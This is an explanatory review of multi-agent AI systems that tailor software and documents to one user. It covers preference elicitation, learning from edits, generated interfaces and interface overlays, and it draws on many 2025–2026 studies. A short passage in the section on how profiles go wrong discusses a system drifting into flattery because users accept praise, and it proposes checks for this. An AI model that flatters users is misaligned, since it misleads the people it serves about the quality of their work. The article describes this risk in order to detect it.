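# Multi-agent AI systems that tailor software and documents to individual users: methods, reliability and oversight

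## What it means for AI agents to tailor software and documents

Tailoring a program or a document means changing it so that it suits one person better than the version everybody else has. Office workers have tailored their tools by hand for decades, with settings menus, spreadsheet formulas and short scripts. Software companies and researchers now give part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text or code on request) that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as file editing, code execution or a web browser. An ordinary chatbot can explain how to change a program, but an agent can also open the program's files, make the change, run the program and try again if the change fails. The result is a personal version, meaning a program or document changed for one user.

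### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical treasurer of a small charity records its spending in an expense app. She once deleted a receipt by mistake, so she wants the app to ask for confirmation before it deletes anything. She also wants it to separate out restricted grants, which the charity may spend only on the purpose the funder stated, because a single balance would not show her how much is available for rent. Finally, she wants separate versions of the annual report for a trustee, a donor and an auditor. The trustee shares legal responsibility for the charity and needs to know whether it can cover its costs. The donor wants to see what the gift paid for. The auditor has to check each figure against a record.

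Suppose the user of an expense app types "ask me before deleting an expense". A single agent could search the app's code for the delete function, add a confirmation box, run the app on sample data and report back. A multi-agent system would split the job. Such a system has two or more agents that work on a job by exchanging messages or files, each with its own context. An agent's context is the text its model has available as it works, made up of its instructions, the files it has opened and the messages so far. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. A worker does one assigned part. Here the orchestrator might assign the code change to one worker and the testing to another.

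When the first worker finishes, it passes the altered file to the second with a short note. Passing a task, message or file from one agent to another is called a hand-off. The second worker deletes a sample expense, and the box appears. But when it ticks five expenses and deletes them together, no box appears. It sends the file back with a description of the fault, the first worker fixes the fault, and the orchestrator shows the treasurer the new screen for her approval. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

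Each worker's context contains only what the system puts there. If the orchestrator's assignment is "check the delete button", the second worker may never try deleting in bulk, and the test will miss what the treasurer was worried about. A developer can read the trace to find where her concern was left out.

### Why rare needs go unmet

The app's maker could add both features itself but has not. Matuschak (2026), a designer of reading and writing tools, attributes this to cost in *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT. Software is expensive to build, so developers need the largest market they can get, and they sell one package to all of it. In *Malleable software*, an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, Litt, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) argue that a central team that tries to satisfy every user of such a package ends up with a bloated product. Good teams therefore learn to decline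 most requests, and many unusual needs like the treasurer's go unmet.

The essay describes a software team that kept its work on index cards taped to a wall, with a special zone for certain cards. When the team moved to a web-based tracker, it could not reproduce the zone and gave up that part of its process. Doctors who used to skip irrelevant fields on a paper form now have to fill them in before they can continue. Existing remedies help only partly. Settings cover only what the developer thought of, and plugins, which are small third-party add-ons, can change only what the developer has opened to them. Open-source code permits any change, but Litt and colleagues point out that even altering the colour of a button can require real expertise.

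In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Geoffrey Litt argued that if code became a hundred times cheaper, many people who now buy software would build it instead, and they would own their tools rather than rent identical copies.

Much the same reasoning applies to documents. The treasurer writes one annual report because writing three would take most of another week, so each reader skips the pages meant for the others. A model can draft the other versions in minutes, but somebody still has to read them. In *From One to Many*, Jaime Teevan, writing as a chief scientist at Microsoft, warns that when people generate content without engaging with it deeply, the burden shifts to the people who receive it. In the treasurer's case, the trustee and the auditor might find the same grant described in two ways and have to work out which description is right.

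### From Smalltalk to coding agents

Programmers had personal versions of their software long before language models. In Smalltalk, a programming system of the 1970s, a user worked inside an "image", a store that held data together with the code acting on it, and could add new tools that operated on what was already there. Emacs, a text editor from the same decade, let an extension alter the text directly, sometimes in a single line of code. But two extensions that acted on the same stretch of text could break each other. Matuschak recalls that org-mode, a popular Emacs extension, spent years rewriting its text-folding feature, and that the rewrite kept breaking other packages.

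Other work tried to reduce the skill required. Allan MacLean and colleagues at the EuroPARC laboratory argued in 1990 that each increase in a user's power to tailor a system should require only a little more skill. Litt and colleagues adopt this idea as the "gentle slope". HyperCard, an Apple program of the 1980s for building stacks of linked cards, had five levels, from read-only use to full programming. Spreadsheets went furthest, and Matuschak counts them as the major success in a long and mostly disappointing effort to let non-programmers build their own software.

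Malleable software is software that its users can reshape, with little effort, to suit their own needs. A 2025 essay used the term for work that Ink & Switch had explored in a series of prototypes. Those listed on Ink & Switch's *Malleable Software* page include Potluck (2022), which turned plain text notes such as recipes into interactive tools; Embark (2023), which added live data to travel plans; and Patchwork (2024–2026), a shared environment with version control for writers and developers.

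Litt and colleagues welcomed AI code generation but did not think it was sufficient. A product that turns a prompt into a new web application leaves three problems unsolved: how to alter a program the user already has, how to make generated tools work together on shared data, and how to make a tiny change directly without asking a model. The treasurer faces the first problem. She wants a confirmation box added to her existing expense app rather than a new app, and an agent cannot edit the app's source code if the maker keeps it closed.

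The same AI assistance achieved much more in Patchwork, an environment built to be modified. While writing the essay there, one co-author used AI to make a tool that counted the words in each section. It took a few minutes to make and worked on the existing document, and another co-author who wanted it installed it from a link. A second tool, for tracking requests for feedback, went largely unused, but the co-authors did not mind because it had taken so little effort to make. They were more concerned about strangers sharing modifications to programs that can access sensitive data, which the essay lists among its unsolved problems.

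Products have since made the idea common, at least on a small scale. The blogger theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, says Claude Artifacts is probably the most widely used example. It gives the user a small working application inside Anthropic's chatbot, and the user is expected to finish it by asking for changes. In March 2026 Matuschak saw non-programmers making dashboards, automations and scripts that connected incompatible systems, mostly for tasks peripheral to their main work. He knew of no filmmakers reshaping their editing software this way. Coding agents had written two complex extensions for him to Obsidian, the writing program he uses daily. He had not supervised the code, and the two extensions worked together. He is an experienced programmer who knew what to ask for, so this is better evidence of what agents can write than of what the treasurer could get them to write.

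The change has been quick inside companies. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) describes how one firm, Imprint, set out in January to have every engineer use the coding agent Claude Code daily, then extended the effort to all other staff in March. By July, it was rolling out an orchestrated "Agent Fleet" because many of its recorded tasks were trivial and handling them from individual engineers' machines did not scale.

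### The objection that agents make tailoring unnecessary

Karri Saarinen, co-founder and chief executive of Linear, which makes software for planning and tracking product work, thinks the malleable-software programme has the wrong goal. In an essay excerpted in the reading notes of howieserious, he calls tool building "a side quest" because people still have to do the job itself, however much they reshape their tools. He thinks users should get better results without having to design their own tools.

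Saarinen's second argument is that agents must read and interpret every custom workflow and configurable layer before they can do anything useful, which he expects to mean more processing, longer delays and higher failure rates. He would keep the core of a program fixed and clear, and let an agent provide flexibility based on what the user wants at the time. A variation that one person needs once would then not permanently change the software.

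Saarinen benefits from this conclusion because he sells a product with a firm structure, but that does not make it wrong. His first argument also has support from elsewhere. According to a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, most people's problems are not "software-shaped", and a friend who learns she can have any app she likes won't think of one and will forget about it. Researchers could test the second argument directly by giving one agent the same tasks in a standard app and in a heavily customised copy, then comparing the cost, time and errors.

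Putting an agent in the loop has drawbacks too. As theahura observes, it makes a program slower, because any action may need several calls to a model, and makes the program's behaviour harder to reason about. An agent that changes the code instead is involved only once per change, rather than every time someone uses the program.

The treasurer's requests divide along this line. The three versions of the annual report fit Saarinen's description well, since the treasurer needs them once a year and an agent can produce them from a stable set of accounts. An agent could also produce the list of restricted grants, or the program could include it. The confirmation box has to be part of the program, because the treasurer needs it when she clicks "delete", and she is not consulting an agent at that moment. Saarinen could fairly answer that a well-designed expense app would confirm deletions for everyone,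 so the app should be improved rather than tailored to her.

The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Litt and colleagues do not want everybody building tools from scratch, which they call a waste of time. Saarinen, in Every's *Transcript* of a podcast conversation, doubts that people will generate their own customer-records systems but expects everyone to have many agents. They disagree about whether those agents should make lasting changes to the user's tools. Saarinen's later post, *Someone behind the software* (2026), gives another reason for caution: a feature can work well by itself and still make the whole product worse, and somebody has to judge whether it does. A design team makes that judgement for a product with thousands of customers, but the user of a personal version has to make it alone and may have no training for it.

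### Why anyone would use several agents

Supporters of multi-agent systems draw on the way people divide work. An agent with a narrow role carries only the instructions and files for that role, so its context contains less that could mislead it. Workers can run at the same time, so three versions of an annual report might take little longer than one. An agent that did not write a change may also catch a fault that the writer missed, as the second worker did with the bulk deletion. These claims need testing because each could fail. Narrow roles require more hand-offs, workers running at the same time may give the same grant different names, and a checker built on the same model as the writer may miss the same faults.

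People who build these systems readily compare them to human teams. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees for 45 to 60 minutes each. All had built or experimented with multi-agent systems at work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other jobs such as product management and design. The researchers mapped the concepts each person used, then looked for themes across the maps.

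Many participants described a group of specialists. One gave the example of a product manager and an engineer, each with their own skills and tools. Others emphasized dividing a task into smaller pieces because they thought each piece was more likely to be completed. Some drew on software engineering and compared agents to small functions with one input and a predictable output. The participants' systems wrote release notes and newsletters, examined suspected phishing emails and automated nurse check-ups.

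The evidence that developers think of these systems as teams is limited, because only seven of the 13 participants contributed to the themes on how they conceived of them. The paper by Naik and colleagues illustrates four analogies: a team of experts, a construction site, a front and back office, and a personal shopping assistant. It credits the last three to a single participant. The researchers also tried to recruit developers outside Microsoft, but only one replied, and they left that person out. They acknowledge that their participants' experience was limited to prototypes and internal team use. Interviews like these can establish how builders think about their systems, but not that a team of agents does better work than one agent.

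The same participants reported that errors grew as they passed from one agent to the next, and that agents got stuck in repetitive loops until somebody noticed. They also found that adding agents made a job harder to predict, because it could take many more paths. One participant preferred to have a person direct the agents, to keep randomness out of complex jobs.

*Agents are power tools*, from GitHub Next, the research group of the code-hosting company GitHub, compares an agent to a chainsaw rather than a colleague, because it is fast and powerful but dangerous in careless hands. Someone who thinks of an agent this way expects to supervise it, instead of relying on it to speak up when an instruction makes no sense, as they might with a colleague.

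Better models may also be reducing the need for a team of agents. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), a practitioner's account, begins in December 2024 with chains of fragile, specialised agents that compensated for the limits of the models at the time. By July 2025 the practitioner had simplified these to an orchestrator and workers. By January 2026 a general-purpose agent was often good enough for 90% of uses, though large problems still had to be divided. Some of the roles that the Microsoft developers described may therefore have compensated for weaknesses that a single agent no longer has. The treasurer's confirmation box seems to need only one agent. It is less clear whether one agent would be enough for the three reports, which have different readers but share a set of figures.

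## Finding out what a user wants

The treasurer's request for a confirmation box was easy to act on. But when she asked for three versions of the annual report, she named the readers without saying how long or formal each version should be. The system has to work out such details, a task researchers call preference elicitation. It keeps the results in a user profile, a record of the person's preferences, role and past choices that it uses for tailoring. The profile can leak, which is one reason to keep it short.

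A system can learn what users want from their descriptions, their choices between examples, the changes they make to drafts, or how they work.

### Asking for a description

Users can write a description of what they like in a minute or two. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 12 people described the screens they liked, and the median answer was 28 words. But people who said they preferred minimal screens sometimes chose dense ones when the extra detail made browsing easier.

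People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, wrote 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs and picked the email for which they would rather have AI drafting help. They then ranked the four factors, putting urgency first with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But effort had the most influence on their actual choices, and urgency had no measurable effect overall.

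When Lai and colleagues used the four factors to predict people's choices, weighting them by people's own rankings gave slightly worse predictions (57.7% correct) than weighting them equally (58.9%). A rule based on choices was right 61.3% of the time. The researchers call the mismatch between rankings and choices a complete inversion, which is too strong because two average ranks were only 0.12 apart. The emails in the study were also imaginary.

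A user's written description is still the best source of facts and firm requirements. For example, a treasurer can write that the auditor must be able to trace every figure to a receipt. A system could not learn this from the treasurer's choices between page layouts, however many it offered.

### Choosing between examples

Peng and colleagues began by measuring how much people's tastes differ. Two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced four versions of each of 100 mobile screens, which made 600 pairs. Twenty people with some training or experience in interface design judged all 600, marking one screen in each pair as better or much better. Each person took between two and a half and four hours.

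On average, two judges picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here it is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25. Agreement reached 72% on forms but was only 54% to 57% on login, camera, media-player and terms pages.

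Thirteen of the judges later explained their choices on the 106 most divisive pairs. They repeatedly mentioned imagery, colour theme, and the trade-offs between readability and visual polish and between simplicity and completeness. They disagreed about what they preferred on each of these factors and about which factors mattered.

Peng and colleagues model a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users, who all start with the same weight. The new user compares eight pairs of screens, which takes two or three minutes. Each answer shifts weight towards the earlier users who would probably have answered the same way.

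Suppose three earlier users have equal weight and would choose screen A over screen B with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The new user chooses A. To update the weights with Bayes' rule, we multiply each weight of one third by the matching probability, which gives 0.30, 0.167 and 0.033. Dividing these by their total, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07.

The paper's own rule has the same form:

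π_new(d) = π_old(d) · p(c | x, d) / Σ π_old(d′) · p(c | x, d′)

Here π(d) is the weight on earlier user d, p(c | x, d) is the probability that this user would give answer c to pair x, and the sum runs over the earlier users. Answers have four grades, from "A much better" to "B much better". The settings include a temperature of 2, which normally means taking the square root of each weight before rescaling. In the illustration this would give 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, so one answer would count for less. The appendix lists a further parameter, λ = 0.5, without defining it.

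The system selects each pair for its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about which earlier users the new user resembles. If all three users in the illustration had a 0.9 probability of choosing A, either answer would leave the weights unchanged, so the expected information gain would be zero.

To predict a choice between two new screens, the method finds the 100 most similar pairs that earlier users judged and combines their verdicts. Verdicts run from −2 to 2, and a positive number favours the first screen. Say the three users gave one such pair verdicts of 2, −1 and −1. These cancel out with equal weights but come to 0.8 with the updated weights, so the method predicts the first screen.

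Peng and colleagues tested the method on each of the 20 judges in turn, treating the other 19 as earlier users. It correctly predicted 61.12% of a judge's choices before the judge had made any comparisons, and 62.05% after eight. The best competing method, adapted from a recommender system, reached 59.80%. A screen-rating model retrained on the eight answers reached about 59%. GPT-5.2 reached 56.78% when given the answers, and 57.98% when it first summarised them as a guide to the user's taste.

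So the eight answers added less than one percentage point, and most of the advantage came from the other people's judgements. The final accuracy is close to the 62.4% rate at which judges agreed with each other, even though the method had to predict choices between screens that nobody in its records had judged.

The online results look better. Twelve new users described their tastes, made eight comparisons and then judged screens that GPT-5.2 had generated for 20 new requests. Peng and colleagues compared their method with three baselines:

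| How the system produced the screen | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Generated candidates from the description, then selected one with the learned weights | 60.35% |
| Generated candidates from the description, then had a model select one using the description | 50.9% |
| Generated a screen from the description | 47.5% |
| Generated a screen with no information about the user | 41.25% |

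Given the same 16 candidates, the two selectors picked the same screen in only 23 of 240 cases, so the method of selection clearly made a difference. It is less clear how much the eight answers contributed, because no baseline used the learned selector with equal weights on all the earlier users, whose pooled taste might account for much of the gain. The instructions for the model that selected screens also put general visual quality ahead of the user's description. A developer who copies the eight questions without a bank of earlier judgements cannot count on the same result.

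Other people's choices can also help match a control to a task. Liu, Sra and Xiao (2026), in *AlignUI*, collected 720 preferences from 50 people on eight image-editing tasks. Each preference recorded which control, such as a slider or a colour wheel, a person favoured for predictable results, low effort or exploring possibilities. In a pilot with ten people, seven found preset buttons the most predictable way to change an image's lightness, but nine preferred a slider for exploring. Given a new task and an aim, AlignUI has GPT-4o look up similar tasks and choose from the controls people preferred.

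In an evaluation with 72 other people (the study section gives 78), participants preferred controls chosen with this data to those GPT-4o chose alone, for all three aims. They also saw the model's written reasons beside each option, so persuasive explanations may have influenced some of them. AlignUI's data describes what a group prefers for a task, so it gives a system a sensible starting point for the treasurer but no information about her own preferences.

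### Learning from edits

People correct drafts anyway, so a system can learn from their corrections without giving them extra work. However, they will get poor drafts until the system has enough edits to learn from.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on edits. The model can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer the edited text to the original, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty to minimize. Imitation suits a user who fixes everything. But if the treasurer fixes only the two worst sentences, the model learns to imitate a draft that is still mostly wrong. Preference training assumes only that her version is better than the original.

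Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on simulated users, played by a language model with hidden tastes that varied with the type of article. They scored each method by how much the user edited the draft, relative to its length, so lower is better. On summaries, with a user who fixed everything, the model scored 0.95 with neither kind of training, 0.54 with imitation, 1.08 with preference training and 0.21 with both. On emails, however, preference training alone did better than the combination, slightly with users who fixed everything and clearly with users who fixed only some faults.

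A selector that tried several trained models and shifted towards the one whose output needed the fewest edits had the smallest worst-case shortfall, by a very narrow margin. But each training set held 10,000 or 20,000 edits, more than the treasurer will ever produce from three versions of one report a year.

A more realistic method for one person is to keep a running list of preferences and give it to the model with each new job. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested this with 30 people, who each edited ten summaries for children or busy managers. The model ignored earlier edits for one group, saw the last five originals with their edited versions for another, and kept a running list for a third. The drafts got closer to the edited versions over time only in the list group, which had eight people.

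Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the list. Everyone in that group seemed to cut sentences and rewrite little, and some showed signs of fatigue. The inferred preferences were also too vague to use. One was that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", with no lengths given, and later summaries were no shorter.

When GPT-4o played the users instead, both methods beat the baseline after one edit. The simulated users' versions for children were almost twice as long as real people's. This difference is a good reason to wait for a human trial before relying on the figures from Misra and colleagues.

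Some edits add facts the agent didn't have, rather than reflect the user's taste. For example, a treasurer might add that a funder phoned to extend its grant, which isn't recorded in any file the agent can read. A model trained to imitate that edit may start making up similar facts.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes from 30,000 patient visits, which a commercial AI scribe had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. Because real edits are not public, they tested training on hospital summaries with simulated edits. These edits used details from summaries that clinicians had written. For one model, training on the raw edits cut a factual accuracy score from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

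Filtering out the unsupported edits largely solved the problem. In a small check, nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital admissions. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on filtered edits instead, it did as well as the original or better in nine.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to separate edits that would help everybody from those that reflected one clinician's habits. Their automatic sorter matched the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, though the experts were unanimous on just 16. The researchers were improving a shared model, so they wanted to discard personal edits. A system that tailors documents to one person needs to keep them, so it would have to make the distinction the sorter was worst at.

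### Watching how people work

A system can also record what a user opens, undoes, skips or accepts. This takes none of her time, but it may intrude on her privacy more than the other methods, and the record seldom shows why she did something. The treasurer may open the list of restricted grants every Monday because she finds it useful, or because she distrusts the total on the main screen. Peng and colleagues suggest that hesitation could show that a user is unsure what she wants, but they did not test the idea, and they leave open how much a system could learn from ordinary use.

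Treating a lack of edits as approval is especially risky. Misra and colleagues give an unedited draft a score of zero, the best possible. Yet in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers who had to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion made far fewer and smaller changes than the researchers had expected. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming they had not taken the task seriously. Some of them may have liked the summary, but researchers cannot tell these cases apart using a log that records only the lack of edits.

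### How profiles go wrong

A profile becomes stale when the person's needs change and the record does not. The treasurer may have wanted a two-page report when the charity had one funder, and need six pages now that it has five. Tastes seem fairly steady over short periods. When the judges in Peng and colleagues' study revisited the divisive pairs, they kept 92.7% of their choices, but that is little evidence that a preference recorded two years ago still holds. Peng and colleagues also point out that a new model may generate different screens and so present trade-offs the user has never considered. A stale entry usually shows up as more edits after a quiet period, or as the user repeatedly reversing the same choice. A system can catch this more easily if it dates every entry and records its source.

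A preference can also be correct but applied in the wrong place. Misra and colleagues describe someone who writes informal emails to friends and formal reviews at work. Similarly, the treasurer's plain wording suits the donor, but an auditor needs the exact accounting term. In such cases the user corrects one type of document and leaves the others unchanged. The profile should store "plain wording for donors" rather than "plain wording". A single edit is not enough evidence to apply a preference to every reader.

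Flattery is harder to detect because the user is pleased with the result. The treasurer may accept a draft that praises their careful management without editing it, and a system that learns from acceptance will then produce more praise. The closest evidence concerns style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, and write similar texts unaided. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by the researchers' automatic measure they remained closer to the model's. Yet the participants felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did.

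When a user says a draft sounds like her, it is debatable whether she is right. She has some authority over what sounds like her, and she may be happy to adopt a new style, but her approval does not show that the system has learned how she writes. A developer can check by comparing the draft with a few paragraphs she wrote alone. To check whether a report on her work flatters her, the developer can generate it again without telling the model whose work it describes, and see whether the praise disappears.

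A person may also prefer something that does not help her. The studies by Peng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues measured which screens or controls people preferred, but neither tested whether those choices helped them finish a task with fewer mistakes. The treasurer might prefer a clean screen with one large balance, even though that balance includes restricted grants she cannot spend on rent. The screen would pass a preference test, but asking her how much money is available for rent would reveal the fault. The equivalent test for a document is to give the trustee's version to a trustee and ask whether the charity can cover its costs.

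### When the system should ask

Every question interrupts the user, so a system should ask only when doing so saves more trouble than it causes. Suppose a system is 80% confident that the trustee wants two pages, and a wrong guess would give the treasurer ten minutes of rework. Guessing would lead to two minutes of rework on average, so a thirty-second question is worth asking. At 98% confidence, the average falls to twelve seconds, and the system should proceed without asking and state its assumption.

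The calculation depends on a realistic estimate of confidence. Peng and colleagues achieved 62% accuracy, which is too low for a system to be sure of anyone's taste in layouts. But a layout is easy to change, so a visible switch is usually better than a question. Asking makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to notice or undo, as with a change to how the app counts restricted money. It also makes sense when an old entry conflicts with a recent edit, or when a preference learned from one reader is about to affect another.

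People predict their own choices poorly, so the system will usually learn more by asking the user to choose between two finished openings for the donor's report than by asking what tone she wants. A direct question is better when the system doesn't know how widely a preference applies. For example, after the treasurer cuts the trustee's report to two pages, the system can ask whether she wants every report that short or only this one.

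## Changing software for one user

Once a system has identified what the user wants, it can, from least to most invasive, change a setting the maker provides, generate a new interface, lay a generated interface over the existing program, or change the source code for that one user. Changing a setting requires only the access every user has, while changing the source code requires access to code that most makers keep private.

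### Changing what the maker allows

A single agent can change a setting. It reads the settings pages, finds the option that matches the request, explains what the option does and switches it on. The treasurer can check the result herself by deleting a test expense.

Users can't change software through its settings if the maker never built the option. They also overlook existing options. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton, 2026) suggests that this is because people get frustrated in the middle of their work but have to fix the problem in a separate configuration screen.

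Adding options to software makes its menus harder to search. In *Gradual Generation of User Interfaces as a Design Method for Malleable Software*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose building a screen in visible stages instead. A video site might first show the categories of video, then their layout, then the details for each video, and finally the colours and spacing. A user who dislikes the layout can go back to that stage and change it. The software maker's designers still decide what people can alter at each stage. Min and colleagues have made three prototype websites but have not yet studied how people use them.

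A software maker can provide hooks, which are places where new code can attach to a program. Sreedhar and colleagues built an email program with such hooks. The user describes a feature, and an agent writes it as a separate module with its own screens and server functions, without changing the core code. The system then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone can inspect before it becomes part of the program. Once the feature is in place, each user can switch it on or off.

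Eight people used the program with their own email for three days. They built features such as a job-application tracker and a page of apartment listings. All eight ended up with a usable feature, though the researchers stepped in with an outside coding agent when the built-in one stalled. On average, participants rated their features 4.38 out of 5 for matching what they had wanted and 3.75 for behaving correctly. One feature, meant to move emails with urgent deadlines to the top of the inbox, sometimes picked emails with no important deadline. Switching off a faulty module leaves the rest of the program unchanged, but it does not recover an email the module has already hidden, such as an interview invitation.

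Every feature closely resembled one the researchers had demonstrated on the first day. Developers who offer hooks should therefore also offer examples, because a user who has never seen a confirmation box added to an app may not think to ask for one.

### Generating a new interface

A generated interface is a screen or tool that a model writes on request. The model can write one without the existing program's code, but it needs access to the program's data, perhaps through an export file or a connection the program's maker allows.

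Google began offering generated interfaces in November 2025, in its Gemini app and in the AI Mode of Google Search. The announcement, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that combines the Gemini 3 Pro model with tools, detailed instructions and programs that correct the model's output.

The model receives instructions before it writes any code. In one early prototype, these were about 3,000 words long and included instructions for the model to plan an interactive page, check facts about people and places with a search, and leave out any control that would not work. The model can then call tools for web search and image generation. A server returns the results to the model to improve quality, or sends them straight to the user's browser for efficiency. The model writes a complete web page, and small programs called post-processors fix common faults.

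In their paper on the system, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) compare this to assembling an instant team of product managers, designers and engineers. But one model does all three jobs, so the system's results are not evidence for using several agents.

To test the system, the researchers sampled 100 requests that people had typed into LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and removed eight unsuitable ones. Two raters compared each pair of results and could prefer either one or neither.

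| Alternative to the generated page | Raters preferred the generated page | Raters preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Page made by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Chatbot answer with headings, lists and tables | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Top Google Search result | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% |

Leviathan and colleagues conclude that the generated pages were at least comparable to the experts' pages half the time. That figure adds the 14.7% of verdicts that were neutral to the 35.3% that favoured the generated pages. They also give each format an Elo rating. On the usual Elo scale, a format that leads another by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. The experts' pages scored 1800.3 and the generated pages 1736.2, a lead of 64.1 points, so the experts' pages should win about 59% of the time. This agrees with the table when neutral verdicts are excluded,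 since 50.0/(50.0 + 35.3) is also about 59%.

The experts were freelance web developers who charged $100 to $130 a page and spent about three to five hours on each. They could use AI tools, but the researchers declined to answer their follow-up questions. A designer who could ask the treasurer what she means by "available" might outperform the model by a wider margin.

The comparison also excludes waiting time, because raters saw pages generated in advance, whereas a user may wait a minute or two for each one. Showing the page as the model writes it cuts the wait roughly in half. That may be acceptable for planning a holiday, but it's too slow for checking a balance several times a day, unless the system saves the page and only refreshes the figures. According to *TaskArtisan* (2026), interfaces in systems of this kind are typically meant for a single session.

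Quality depends heavily on the model. On the LMArena requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced output errors 60% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29%, while the three newer models produced none. The researchers still warn of occasional errors in the code, and in their announcement they mention occasional inaccuracies in the content.

### Planning before writing the code

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech, have the model write a plan before it writes an interface. The model first lists the user's requirements, then maps the screens and the routes between them. It also describes each component as a finite state machine, which consists of the states a component can be in, the events that can happen to it, and a rule δ giving the next state for each combination. A confirmation box for the treasurer would need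 three rules:

δ(list, press delete) = asking

δ(asking, confirm) = deleted

δ(asking, cancel) = list

The plan has no rule that goes directly from the list to a deleted expense. If the app also allows bulk deletion, the plan needs a rule for that event too. A missing rule is easier to spot in the plan than in several pages of code.

The model next turns the plan into code, using ready-made parts such as charts and calculators. It then writes a marking scheme for the request, scores several candidates out of 100 and reworks the best one. The cycle stops when a candidate scores at least 90 or after five rounds. Since a model both writes and marks the interfaces, a high score may only reflect a bias toward its own output.

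Human judgements are better evidence. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 write 100 requests across ten subjects, and three people compared the results for each one. By majority vote, the generated interface beat Claude 3.7's chat answer on 84% of requests and lost on 12%. The paper's claim of "up to a 72% improvement" in human preference matches the gap between these two figures, so it means 72 percentage points. Before the comparison, the researchers removed the small applications that came with 26% of Claude's chat answers, leaving only text. The generated interface beat GPT-4o's chat answers by a smaller margin, 69% to 30%.

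A more useful comparison for developers is with Claude 3.7 when it was simply told to solve the request with an interface. The planned interfaces won by 75% to 17%, a margin that reflects the combined effect of the plan, the ready-made parts and the repeated scoring. People preferred the generated interface for 93.8% of requests about data analysis, but only 50% of those about advanced AI and machine learning, where a written explanation often did as well.

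Planning matters more when the user makes a second request. Cao, Jiang and Xia (2025), in *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model*, explain that if a model rewrites the code after every request, the new version may differ abruptly from the old one. The new version may also organise the user's data differently, which leaves it unclear how to transfer the existing data.

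Jelly, a research prototype, generates a data model before it builds the interface. The model has a schema, which lists the things involved in the task and how they relate, and a dependency graph, which records what must change when something else does. Fixed rules then turn the model into lists, maps and other controls. In one example, a woman planning a dinner party tells Jelly that she and a friend are vegan. Jelly adds a dietary restriction to each guest and a suitability label to each dish, and flags the dishes that break a restriction. Jelly extends the existing model to do this, so the guest list and menu stay in place.

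For the treasurer, the schema would connect each expense to a grant and each grant to its permitted purpose. The money available for rent would depend on the total balance and the unspent restricted grants. If she later asked for a chart instead of a list, the calculation would not change. But Cao and colleagues do not address how to fill the data model with accurate data, and a good schema cannot correct an expense assigned to the wrong grant. *Software as Content* (2026) points out that Jelly has no continuously running agent. The system calls a language model to update the schema, and the user does the task.

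*Maru* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) records four kinds of rule about how a person organises information: how they group items, which items belong under others, what comes first, and what they mean by particular words. Someone looking for an apartment might group listings by neighbourhood, put the shortest commute first and define "affordable" as under $1,800 a month. Maru applies these rules to each new screen, even when the display changes from a map to a table.

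In a 12-person study, approval of Maru's interfaces fell from 74% at first to 61% later in the session. Without the saved rules, it fell from 71% to 33%. Participants created 97% of their rules through ordinary requests and actions such as sorting a list, so they rarely had to edit the rules directly. The rules hindered participants when they moved to a different part of the task or had accumulated rules that were no longer relevant. A treasurer who groups expenses by grant all year may want them by date when she is looking for a missing receipt, so the system should let her suspend a rule without deleting it.

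### Laying an interface over an existing program

*Interface Quilt* (Qiu, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) places a generated interface, called an interface patch, on top of a running program. An overlay like this can put a confirmation box in front of the delete button, which a generated page cannot do because it leaves the original program as it was.

Qiu and colleagues rank systems by how much access they have to a program. The fullest access is to the source code, followed by the APIs the maker has published, the underlying toolkit or operating system, the descriptions that programs provide for screen readers, and finally the pixels on the screen. Pixels are available for any program with a visible interface, but a system that has only pixels must infer what each button does. Interface Quilt works from pixels and controls the mouse and keyboard.

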